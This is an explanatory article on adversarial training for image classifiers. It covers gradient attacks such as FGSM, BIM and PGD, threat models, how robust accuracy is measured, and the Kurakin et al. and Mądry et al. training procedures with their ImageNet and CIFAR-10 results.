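# Adversarial training: the Madry et al. and Kurakin et al. procedures

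## Adversarial examples, and one-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters some or all of the inputs so that the current classifier is likely to misclassify them, and the classifier then learns from the altered inputs and their correct labels. Two versions are standard reference points. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They altered half the images in each training batch with a fast one-step attack and left the other half clean. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked with smaller images and altered every one with a slower attack that takes several steps. How well either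 procedure works depends heavily on the attack it uses.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. These probabilities depend on a large set of numbers called the weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct class receives a high probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

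The program that does the training works in small steps. It draws a minibatch (32 labelled images, say), averages the loss over them, and uses an algorithm known as backpropagation to compute the gradient, which tells it how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the average loss on the minibatch, and η for the learning rate, a small number. Kurakin and colleagues ran about 150,000 of these steps.

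Backpropagation can just as easily compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. This gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The attacks used in adversarial training all use it to change the image in a way that increases the loss, whereas a training step changes the weights to reduce the loss.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An altered image usually looks the same to a person. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the modern subject to work on spam filters in 2004, and credits Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. with independently discovering in 2013 how to build such inputs by gradient optimisation. Szegedy et al. showed that the neural networks then used for image classification were easy to manipulate with these inputs, and coined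 the term "adversarial example".

The changes can be very small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave the photograph. The changes can also work without a perfect digital copy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong.

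Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size, and Goodfellow and colleagues offer a simple explanation based on a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a small image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, if every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.25, each pixel adds only 0.0125 to the output, but together they add 9.8. If the signs of the shifts were random, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.35. In their test, a linear model that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images altered this way.

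Deep networks are not linear, but according to this argument they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same thing to happen. Researchers have also proposed other causes, including one mentioned by NIST, that classifiers rely on image features that do not match human perception. The attacks work regardless of which explanation is right.

### Threat models

An attacker with no limits can trivially change a classifier's output from "dog" to "cat" by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or too easy to refute.

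The attacker is usually limited to images within a certain distance of the original. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition. Given an image x that the classifier correctly labels as class c, the attacker may use any valid image z whose distance from x, under a chosen measure, is at most a perturbation budget ε. If the classifier's top class for z is not c, then z is an adversarial example.

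For images the most common measure is the l-infinity norm, which is simply the largest change to any single pixel value. Writing δ for the perturbation, the condition is

max over all pixels i of |δ_i| ≤ ε

The images that satisfy this constraint form the l-infinity ball, which is shaped like a box. The attacker may change all the pixel values at once, moving each one independently within its own interval, from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. In "Adversarial examples in the physical world", Kurakin et al. also keep every value between 0 and 255 so that the result remains a valid image.

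The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. Shifting every value by 8 uses the whole of an l-infinity budget of 8 and has an l2 norm of about 443. Shifting a single value by 100 has an l2 norm of only 100 but exceeds the l-infinity budget. A robustness figure for one norm therefore does not carry over to the other.

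Papers report budgets on two scales, 0 to 255 and 0 to 1. Those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet often use the first, where a budget of 8 equals 0.031 on the second. For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3, or 76.5 out of 255. Digits stay readable under changes this large because they are nearly all black or white. The natural ceiling is 0.5, since that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which no classifier can achieve against a competent attacker. They take this as evidence that the paper's one-step test was unreliable.

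Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is highly limited and matches real threats poorly. NIST describes a supporting case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. The norm-bounded threat model is still worth studying because it is precise, and because a classifier that fails against invisible changes to pixels will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. However, robustness to invisible changes does not imply robustness to such an attacker.

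### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks sometimes work better in practice, even though every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. Carlini and colleagues explain that many untargeted attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in one particular other class. Croce and Hein compared the two forms of one attack on 36 combinations of classifier and threat model from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted form, which tried nine target classes in turn, beat the untargeted form with five random restarts in 35 of them.

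A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the model returns when queried. Many levels of access lie between these two. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use a transfer attack, which involves building adversarial images on their own model and then using them against the target. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to make related mistakes.

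An attack built on a different network works less well than one built with direct access to the target. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under a seven-step white-box attack, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. When they built the same attack on an independently trained copy, the original network's accuracy was 64.2%. When they built it on a copy that had received only ordinary training, the original network's accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as on unaltered images.

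Resistance to white-box attackers implies resistance to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold, so evaluations that use only transfer attacks call for caution. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have long followed.

All of this work uses two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and a stated budget, and the figure is hard to interpret without both. Kurakin and colleagues use "adversarial image" for any image an attack procedure produces, including those the classifier still labels correctly. Adversarial training needs this broader definition because it trains the classifier on every image the attack produces.

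### One-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. Its derivation is short. Near the image x, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + … + g_n·δ_n

where g_i is the gradient for pixel i. Each δ_i may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. To make the sum as large as possible, the attacker sets each δ_i to +ε where the gradient is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The result is

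FGSM: x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

with y the correct label. Only the sign of the gradient matters. If three pixels have gradients of 0.3, −0.01 and −2 and the budget is 8, they move by +8, −8 and −8, even though the second hardly affects the loss. The whole attack needs one gradient computation. For a simple linear classifier with two classes (logistic regression) it is exact, in that no other perturbation within the budget does more harm. For a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at a single point.

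The one-step attack is effective against an undefended ImageNet network. Kurakin and colleagues report error rates of about 63% to 69% for perturbation budgets between 2 and 32 out of 255, compared with roughly 22% on clean images for the same kind of network.

Their own preferred one-step attack for training changes two things in the formula. It replaces the correct label with the class that the network considers least likely for the image, y_LL, and it replaces the plus sign with a minus:

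Step l.l.: x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y_LL)), where y_LL is the class y with the smallest p(y | x)

Step l.l., short for "one-step least likely class", reduces the loss for the class the model considers least likely, whereas FGSM moves away from the correct label. The two attacks use the same step size and the same amount of computation, except that step l.l. must first find the least likely class. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" explains that this class was chosen because ImageNet contains many similar classes, and an attack that turns one breed of sled dog into another is not very interesting. The least likely class for a photograph of a dog might be an aeroplane. Targeting this class also means that the attack never uses the correct label.

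Both attacks share a weakness, which a loss with a single input is enough to show. Let d be the perturbation, let the budget be 1, and let the loss be

L(d) = 5 + 2d − 3d², for d between −1 and 1

At d = 0 the loss is 5 and its slope, 2 − 6d, is 2. Because the slope is positive, FGSM moves the full distance to d = 1. The loss there is 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, not the 7 it would be if the loss were a straight line, so the attack has lowered the loss it was meant to raise. FGSM stepped past the true maximum at d = 1/3, where the loss is 5.33.

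How much this matters depends on the budget. In this example, FGSM would have found the best allowed point with a budget of 1/3 or less, and with any budget up to 2/3 it would at least not have lowered the loss. One-step attacks work reasonably well when the box is small enough that the loss curves little inside it, and they get worse as the box grows.

Something similar seems to happen on real images. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with step l.l. and measured an accuracy of 27.2% at a budget of 8 and 29.5% at a budget of 16. A budget of 16 allows every image that a budget of 8 allows, so accuracy under an ideal attack could not rise with the larger budget, and the 2.3-point increase is due to a failure of step l.l.

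### Multi-step attacks

An obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and look at the slope again after each one. In the toy example, steps of 0.25 from d = 0 give this path:

| Step | d | Slope at d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.31 |

The first step reaches 5.31, close to the maximum of 5.33. After that, the attack moves back and forth across the peak because the step is too large to land on it.

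The basic iterative method, BIM, does this for a whole image. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in the physical-world paper:

BIM: x_0 = x, then x_(t+1) = Clip{ x_t + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x_t, y)) }

The multi-step attack differs from FGSM in three ways. Its step size α is smaller than the budget ε. It computes a new gradient at each point x_t, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at x. After each step, it also clips any pixel outside its allowed interval to the nearest endpoint, so the steps cannot add up to a change of more than ε in any pixel.

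Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and ran the attack for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations. That gives 5 iterations for a budget of 4, 10 for a budget of 8, and 20 for a budget of 16. Above 16 the first expression is smaller, so a budget of 32 gets 36 iterations. A pixel that moves by 1 at a time needs ε steps to get from its starting value to the edge of its interval, and the rule allows a few more. They describe the rule as a heuristic that also kept the amount of computation in the experiments manageable. The method's main drawback is the computation it requires, since ten iterations need ten gradient computations and FGSM needs one.

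Changing the label and sign in BIM, as step l.l. does in FGSM, gives an iterative least-likely-class attack called "iter. l.l." Kurakin and colleagues tested these attacks at a budget of 16 on an undefended ImageNet network and found that accuracy fell from about 78% to 29.5% under step l.l., 25.9% under BIM, and 0.7% under iter. l.l. In this test, BIM lowered accuracy only slightly more than the one-step attack did, but iterating toward a fixed target class lowered it almost to zero.

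The ranking reversed when Kurakin et al. transferred the images to another model. They used two networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. They built attacks on the first at a budget of 16, kept the images that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled the second. The share was 56% for FGSM, 46% for BIM, and 13% for iter. l.l. They suggested, but did not test, that this happens because iterative attacks overfit to the exact weights of the model used to build them.

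Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the attack that Mądry and colleagues use for training. The name belongs to a much older method for optimising a function under constraints: take a gradient step, and if it leaves the permitted region, go to the nearest permitted point. For an l-infinity box the nearest permitted point is what clipping produces, so the "projection" in PGD and the clipping in BIM are the same operation. The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The one substantive difference from BIM is the starting point:

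PGD: x_0 = x + a random perturbation within the budget, then x_(t+1) = Π{ x_t + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x_t, y)) }

where Π stands for the projection. (The formula as printed in the 2017 paper has the gradient at x instead of x_t. Read literally, that would repeat the same move at every step, and from the clean image it would end up where FGSM does.) Carlini and colleagues call BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start, and they warn that testing a defence against both adds little. Usage varies, too. Croce and Hein apply the name PGD to the attack with or without the random start.

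BIM always starts at the clean image, so every run on a fixed model follows the same path to the same point. PGD's random start lets an attacker run it from, for example, fifty different points and keep the result with the highest loss. The random start also helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading, which is one form of gradient masking.

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 100 and the budget is 8, so the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 95. The attack then takes seven steps of 2, the setting Mądry and colleagues used to train on CIFAR-10, and the gradient is positive at every step. The pixel goes to 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 107 and then 109, which is outside the interval, so the projection returns it to 108. If it had started at 92, it would have reached only 106, because the seven steps total 14 and the interval is 16 wide. On MNIST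 they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, which is enough to go from the centre of the interval to either edge but again not enough to cross it.

A fixed step size has drawbacks. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD tends to level off after a few iterations at a loss below what is attainable, so an attack with many iterations can seem stronger than it is. Their variant, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. On the toy loss at d = 0.25, halving the step to 0.125 leads to d = 0.375 and a loss of 5.328, which is close to the maximum. It is harder to determine whether PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, as Mądry and colleagues conjecture.

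### Why measured robust accuracy can only fall

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. There are far too many perturbations to check them all on a large network, so researchers run attacks instead. If an attack succeeds on an image, it produces a perturbation that anyone can check, which proves that the network isn't robust on that image within the budget. If the attack fails, there may be no such perturbation, or the attack may have missed one.

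The measured figure is therefore an upper bound. Suppose that one attack breaks a classifier on 40 of 100 test images, and that another breaks it on 35, of which 10 are new. Taken singly, the attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 65%. Taken together they give 50%, since 50 images have now failed under at least one attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring defences in this way, image by image. In symbols, for a collection A of attacks and n test images,

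R(A) = (1/n) · Σ_i min over a in A of 1[ f(a(x_i)) = y_i ]

where f is the classifier and the bracket is 1 if it gets the attacked image right and 0 otherwise. Adding an attack to A can turn a 1 into a 0 and can never do the opposite. A new attack may of course be worse than the old ones and report a higher number on its own. The number that counts is the running minimum, and that has only one direction in which to go.

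The measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues depended on the attack. With the same weights and the same budget of 8, it was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to test a CIFAR-10 model from the same group whose published accuracy under attack was 47.04%. The strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 44.28%, and the four together reduced it to 44.04%.

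A longer record exists for MNIST. In the *MNIST Challenge* (2017) of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, the organisers trained one network, invited others to attack it at a budget of 0.3, and published a leaderboard of the results. These are some of the white-box entries:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
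| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

The network was the same throughout, but testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by more than eight percentage points, and testing it only with transfer attacks, the best of which left its accuracy at 92.76%, would have overstated it by almost five. After the first day of the white-box leaderboard, nearly four years of new attacks lowered the accuracy by only another 1.62 points. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that 88% is close to the network's true accuracy under attack.

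Other models' measured accuracy has been less stable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and other datasets, lists the 2024 model MeanSparse at 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack and 68.94% under an attack that substitutes an approximate gradient.

Some simple checks can reveal that an attack is too weak. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations: if the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. They estimate that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8 and a step of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, many more than the seven steps Mądry and colleagues used in training. An iterative attack should also beat a one-step attack. A larger budget should never help the defender, and a large enough budget should reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. Step l.l. on ImageNet, with results of 27.2% and 29.5%,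 would have failed one of these checks.

Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For some networks, mostly ones designed for such proofs, researchers can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer on particular images. Croce and Hein tested one such MNIST model at a budget of 0.3. Its developers had proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and the model still classified 93.96% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy on those images is between these two figures.

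## The Kurakin et al. procedure: half clean, half adversarial batches

The 2016 procedure, Kurakin training for short, extends a method that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on handwritten digits. In the paper that introduced FGSM, they trained a network on two losses at once, one for the clean image and one for the same image after an FGSM attack:

J = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

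Goodfellow et al. set α to 0.5, which gives the clean and adversarial versions of each image equal weight. This first guess worked well enough that they tried no other value. They generate new adversarial images against the current network at every step, so the images stay difficult as the weights change. Szegedy et al. had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Their attack ran a slow optimisation for each image, which made large experiments impractical, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient per image.

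On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this training cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still got 86% to 90% of FGSM images wrong. For a network with 1,600 units per layer, the error rate on clean digits also fell, from 1.14% after ordinary training to an average of 0.78% after adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore described the method as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting to the training set. They also thought it was clearly useful only for networks with enough capacity to learn to resist the attack, which a linear model lacks.

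In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) soon introduced a variant that perturbed every image in the batch and trained only on the perturbed versions, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet, they had to decide how much of each batch to perturb.

### The algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time. It uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by their mean and spread over the current minibatch. Earlier adversarial training had mostly involved small networks without batch normalisation. Kurakin and colleagues recommend it for large networks, and found it important to put clean and adversarial images into the same batch before each training step. This is probably because the two kinds of image produce different means and spreads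 inside the network, while at test time the network has to use the same mean and spread for both.

Their algorithm has seven lines:

1. Set the weights of the network to random values.
2. Start a loop.
3. Read a minibatch of m labelled images from the training set.
4. Attack the first k of them, using the network's current weights.
5. Build a new minibatch from the k adversarial images and the m − k images left alone.
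6. Take one training step on the new minibatch.
7. Go back to line 3 until training has converged.

The training step in line 6 holds the altered pixels fixed, and each adversarial image keeps its correct label. The step therefore doesn't account for how the attack would change with the new weights. The attack uses those weights only when line 4 runs again on another batch.

Line 5 replaces k clean images with their adversarial versions. A batch of 32 with k = 16 therefore still holds 32 images, and the clean versions of the 16 attacked photographs have no effect on that training step. The earlier objective of Goodfellow and colleagues would instead use both the clean and adversarial versions of all 32 photographs, giving 64 terms in the loss.

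Over a whole run, a photograph still appears both clean and altered. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports a run of 187 passes through the training set, of which the first 12 or so used only clean images. If chance decides which half of the batch a photograph lands in, the average photograph appeared about 100 times clean and 87 times altered.

Researchers still use the half-and-half batch. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* kept it, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes an option to attack half the samples in one step and leave the rest clean. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) also uses PGD to attack only part of each batch, but it computes a clean loss over every image, so the adversarial images are added to the clean ones instead of replacing them.

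### The loss and the settings

The loss has a separate control for how much each adversarial image counts:

Loss = [ Σ over clean images of L(x_i, y_i) + λ · Σ over adversarial images of L(x_i_adv, y_i) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Kurakin and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch size, m | 32 on each of 50 machines | None stated |
| Adversarial images, k | 16 | More of them lowered clean accuracy and barely improved accuracy under attack |
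| Weight of each adversarial image, λ | 0.3 | None stated |
| Budget, ε | Drawn separately for each image, from 0 to 16 | A fixed budget gave robustness to that budget only |
| Attack | Step l.l. | Good accuracy on both clean and adversarial images |
| Delay | Clean images only for the first 10,000 steps | Many experiments could start from one partly trained network |
| Length | About 150,000 steps | Accuracy peaked between 130,000 and 150,000 |

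With these values the denominator is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8. Each clean image has a weight of 1/20.8, or 4.8%, and each adversarial image has a weight of 0.3/20.8, or 1.4%. The clean half of the batch gets 77% of the total weight and the adversarial half gets 23%, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues split the weight evenly.

These are shares of the weight, and an image's influence also depends on the size of its loss. If the clean images have an average loss of 1 and the adversarial ones an average loss of 4, the clean half contributes 0.77 to the total and the adversarial half 0.92. The two halves contribute equally when the average adversarial loss is about 3.3 times the clean one. Adversarial images can therefore contribute most of the loss early in training, while the network still misclassifies most of them, and a smaller share as it learns to classify them.

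The budget is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at two standard deviations, so it never exceeds 16. About half the budgets are below 5, and fewer than 30% exceed 8. Roughly one in ten is below 1, the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can record, so some of the "adversarial" half is nearly clean. Kurakin and colleagues also kept budgets to 16 or less in the physical-world paper, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

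To choose the attack, Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on seven one-step attacks and two kinds of random noise, and tested most of them with FGSM after 90,000 steps. Training on step l.l. gave 76.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.2% on FGSM images at a budget of 16. A version that aims at a random class instead of the least likely one did equally well, with 76.4% and 72.5%. Training on FGSM appeared to do better under attack, at 83.2%, but its clean accuracy was only 74.9%, and accuracy should not be higher on attacked images than on clean ones. They attributed this to label leaking, which occurs because FGSM uses the correct label to alter the image and the network can learn to recognise traces of that label. Training on random noise again failed, giving about 32% on FGSM images, compared with 36.7% for a network with no adversarial training.

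The delay was for convenience. Starting the attacks after 10,000 steps made no statistically significant difference, but longer delays lowered accuracy at large budgets by up to four percentage points.

The extra computation is modest. Count one forward and one backward pass on one image as a unit of work. An ordinary training step on 32 images then costs 32 units. Step l.l. needs one forward pass, which identifies the least likely class, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the pixels, so attacking 16 images adds 16 units. The step costs 48 units, half as much again as ordinary training, or about 47% more over the whole run once the clean-only phase is included. For an attack with s gradient steps, the cost relative to ordinary training is roughly

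1 + k·s/m

With half the batch adversarial, this comes to 1.5 for step l.l. and 11 for BIM with 20 iterations, the number given by the BIM rule for a budget of 16.

### Results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which were not used in training. The figures below are top-1 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the network ranked the correct class first. The multi-step results come from slightly earlier in training, at 140,000 steps, when clean accuracy was 78.3% for the ordinary network and 77.4% for the adversarially trained one.

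| Test images | Ordinary training | Kurakin training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step l.l., budget 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| Step l.l., budget 8 | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Step l.l., budget 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM, budget 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| BIM, budget 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iter. l.l., budget 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iter. l.l., budget 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The procedure recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack used in training, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. It also helped against the other one-step attacks tested. It gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks. Accuracy on iter. l.l. images at the full budget rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%, and the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under BIM at every budget tested.

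Accuracy on one-step adversarial examples was a percentage point higher at a budget of 8 than at a budget of 2, a difference too large to be sampling error with 50,000 images. As with the undefended network, step l.l. must have been missing errors.

Adversarial training slightly reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, although the same kind of training had improved it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser in both cases. A regulariser helps networks trained on small datasets because they tend to overfit. Large networks on ImageNet still make many mistakes on their own training images, so a regulariser can raise the training error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended adversarial training when a model overfits, or when security matters more than a small loss of accuracy.

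### How much of the batch to attack

In a separate experiment, Kurakin and colleagues varied k from 0 to 32 and tested each network on clean and step l.l. images. The second column below gives the adversarial images' share of the loss weight, assuming λ stayed at 0.3.

| Adversarial images, k | Share of weight | Clean accuracy | Step l.l., budget 2 | Step l.l., budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
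| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first four adversarial images per batch, which had 4% of the weight. They more than doubled accuracy under attack and had no measurable effect on clean accuracy. Going from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, and any improvement in accuracy under attack was too small to distinguish from sampling error, which is about 0.4 points either way for each figure. Kurakin and colleagues chose 16 as a reasonable compromise. The last row uses fully adversarial batches, as Huang and colleagues did, but with a different attack. Kurakin and colleagues believed that such batches had not reduced clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because those datasets are small.

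This experiment supports mixed batches less strongly than it appears to. Changing k changes both the number of adversarial images and their total weight, and at k = 32, λ cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the loss becomes a plain average over adversarial images. Varying λ with k held fixed would have separated the two effects. More importantly, the test attack was step l.l., to which these networks had already adapted. The table therefore gives the best mixture for resisting step l.l. The best mixture for resisting a stronger attack could be different, so later researchers repeated the comparison with PGD.

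### Larger networks

The original network may have been too small to be both robust and accurate on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues first made it deeper by adding two of the blocks of layers that make up Inception networks. After adversarial training, the deeper network scored 78.1% on clean images, 75.4% on step l.l. images at a budget of 2, and 74.4% at a budget of 16, compared with 77.6%, 73.5% and 73.9% for the standard-sized network. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points in the deeper network and 0.8 points in the standard-sized one, but that difference is well within sampling error.

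Adding blocks changes several things about a network at once, so Kurakin et al. ran a more controlled experiment on width. They multiplied the number of filters (the units that scan an image for local patterns) in every convolutional layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights. At each width, they trained one network normally and one adversarially. Because wider networks are also more accurate on clean images, they measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. At a budget of 16, this ratio for the adversarially trained network of standard size is 73.9/77.6, or 0.95, under step l.l., and 1.5/77.4, or 0.02, under iter. l.l.

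With ordinary training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width. With adversarial training, it rose consistently with width, and under one-step attacks it approached 1 for double-width networks. Under multi-step attacks, the upward trend had some exceptions, and no network came near 1. Mądry and colleagues later agreed that capacity matters for adversarial training. However, the one-step ratios are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because step l.l. already missed errors in the standard network. A wider network might score well because it resists the attack or because the attack works even less well on it.

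### Transfer between networks

Kurakin and colleagues thought that white-box multi-step attacks largely required access to the network's weights, which would make poor results against them matter less. Their transfer test measured how often images that had fooled one network also fooled a second. Between two copies of Inception v3, iter. l.l. images transferred far less often than FGSM images. From Inception v3 to the newer Inception v4, 47% of FGSM images transferred, compared with 33% of BIM images and 9% of iter. l.l. images. Because the attacks that adversarial training had failed to stop transferred least, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that there was indirect protection against black-box attackers.

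Their own figures show that part of this pattern depends on how one counts. If an attacker sent all the images without filtering them, the second copy of Inception v3 misclassified about as many BIM images (51%) as FGSM images (52%). BIM fools the first network more often, which makes up for its lower transfer rate. Only iter. l.l. remained clearly weaker, at 32%, on a network that gets about 22% of clean images wrong. If an error counts only when the correct class is missing from the network's top five, BIM does fall behind FGSM, with an error rate of 17% against 28%.

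A direct test contradicted the conclusion about black-box attackers. Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, attacked the adversarially trained Inception v3 at a budget of 16. Step l.l. images built on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while those built on an undefended Inception v4 produced 36.3%, so an attacker did better without access to the target than with it. The strongest transferred attack they tried raised the error rate to 40.8%. One-step attacks were the most damaging of the transferred attacks, which agrees with the finding that multi-step images transfer less well. That finding did not mean the network was safe, because its good results against one-step attacks built on itself did not extend to those built on other networks.

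Even the poor transfer of multi-step attacks turned out to be something attackers could change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe a contest held in 2017 in which one team won both attack tracks with a modified BIM. At each iteration the attack adds the new gradient to a running sum of the earlier ones and moves along the sign of the total:

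g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇x L / ‖∇x L‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values stops any single iteration from dominating. The running sum, called momentum, steadies the direction of the attack so that it depends less on the details of any one network. The team also attacked several networks at once, including the adversarially trained Inception v3. This made untargeted attacks transfer far better, but the team saw no transfer with targeted attacks.

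The source network also affects how well attacks transfer. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) built attacks on a network they had trained against multi-step attacks, and used them on a network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The most effective, an iterative attack aimed at a random class, cut the target's black-box accuracy from a reported 66.6% to 47.1%. Low transfer was therefore limited to particular attacks built on particular networks, and a defender could not count on it.

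### The attempt to train on multi-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious response to the multi-step results, which was to use multi-step attacks in training. They reported the outcome in a few sentences, without figures. The training took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust, and they could not keep it from significantly reducing clean accuracy. They guessed that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

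A second possible explanation is the attack. According to Kannan and colleagues, the failed attempt used BIM, which lacks PGD's random start. Mądry and colleagues succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with PGD, and in their competition report, Kurakin and colleagues credit the random start with keeping adversarial training from overfitting to one attack, at least on small datasets. But the successful experiments also used much smaller images and only ten classes, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

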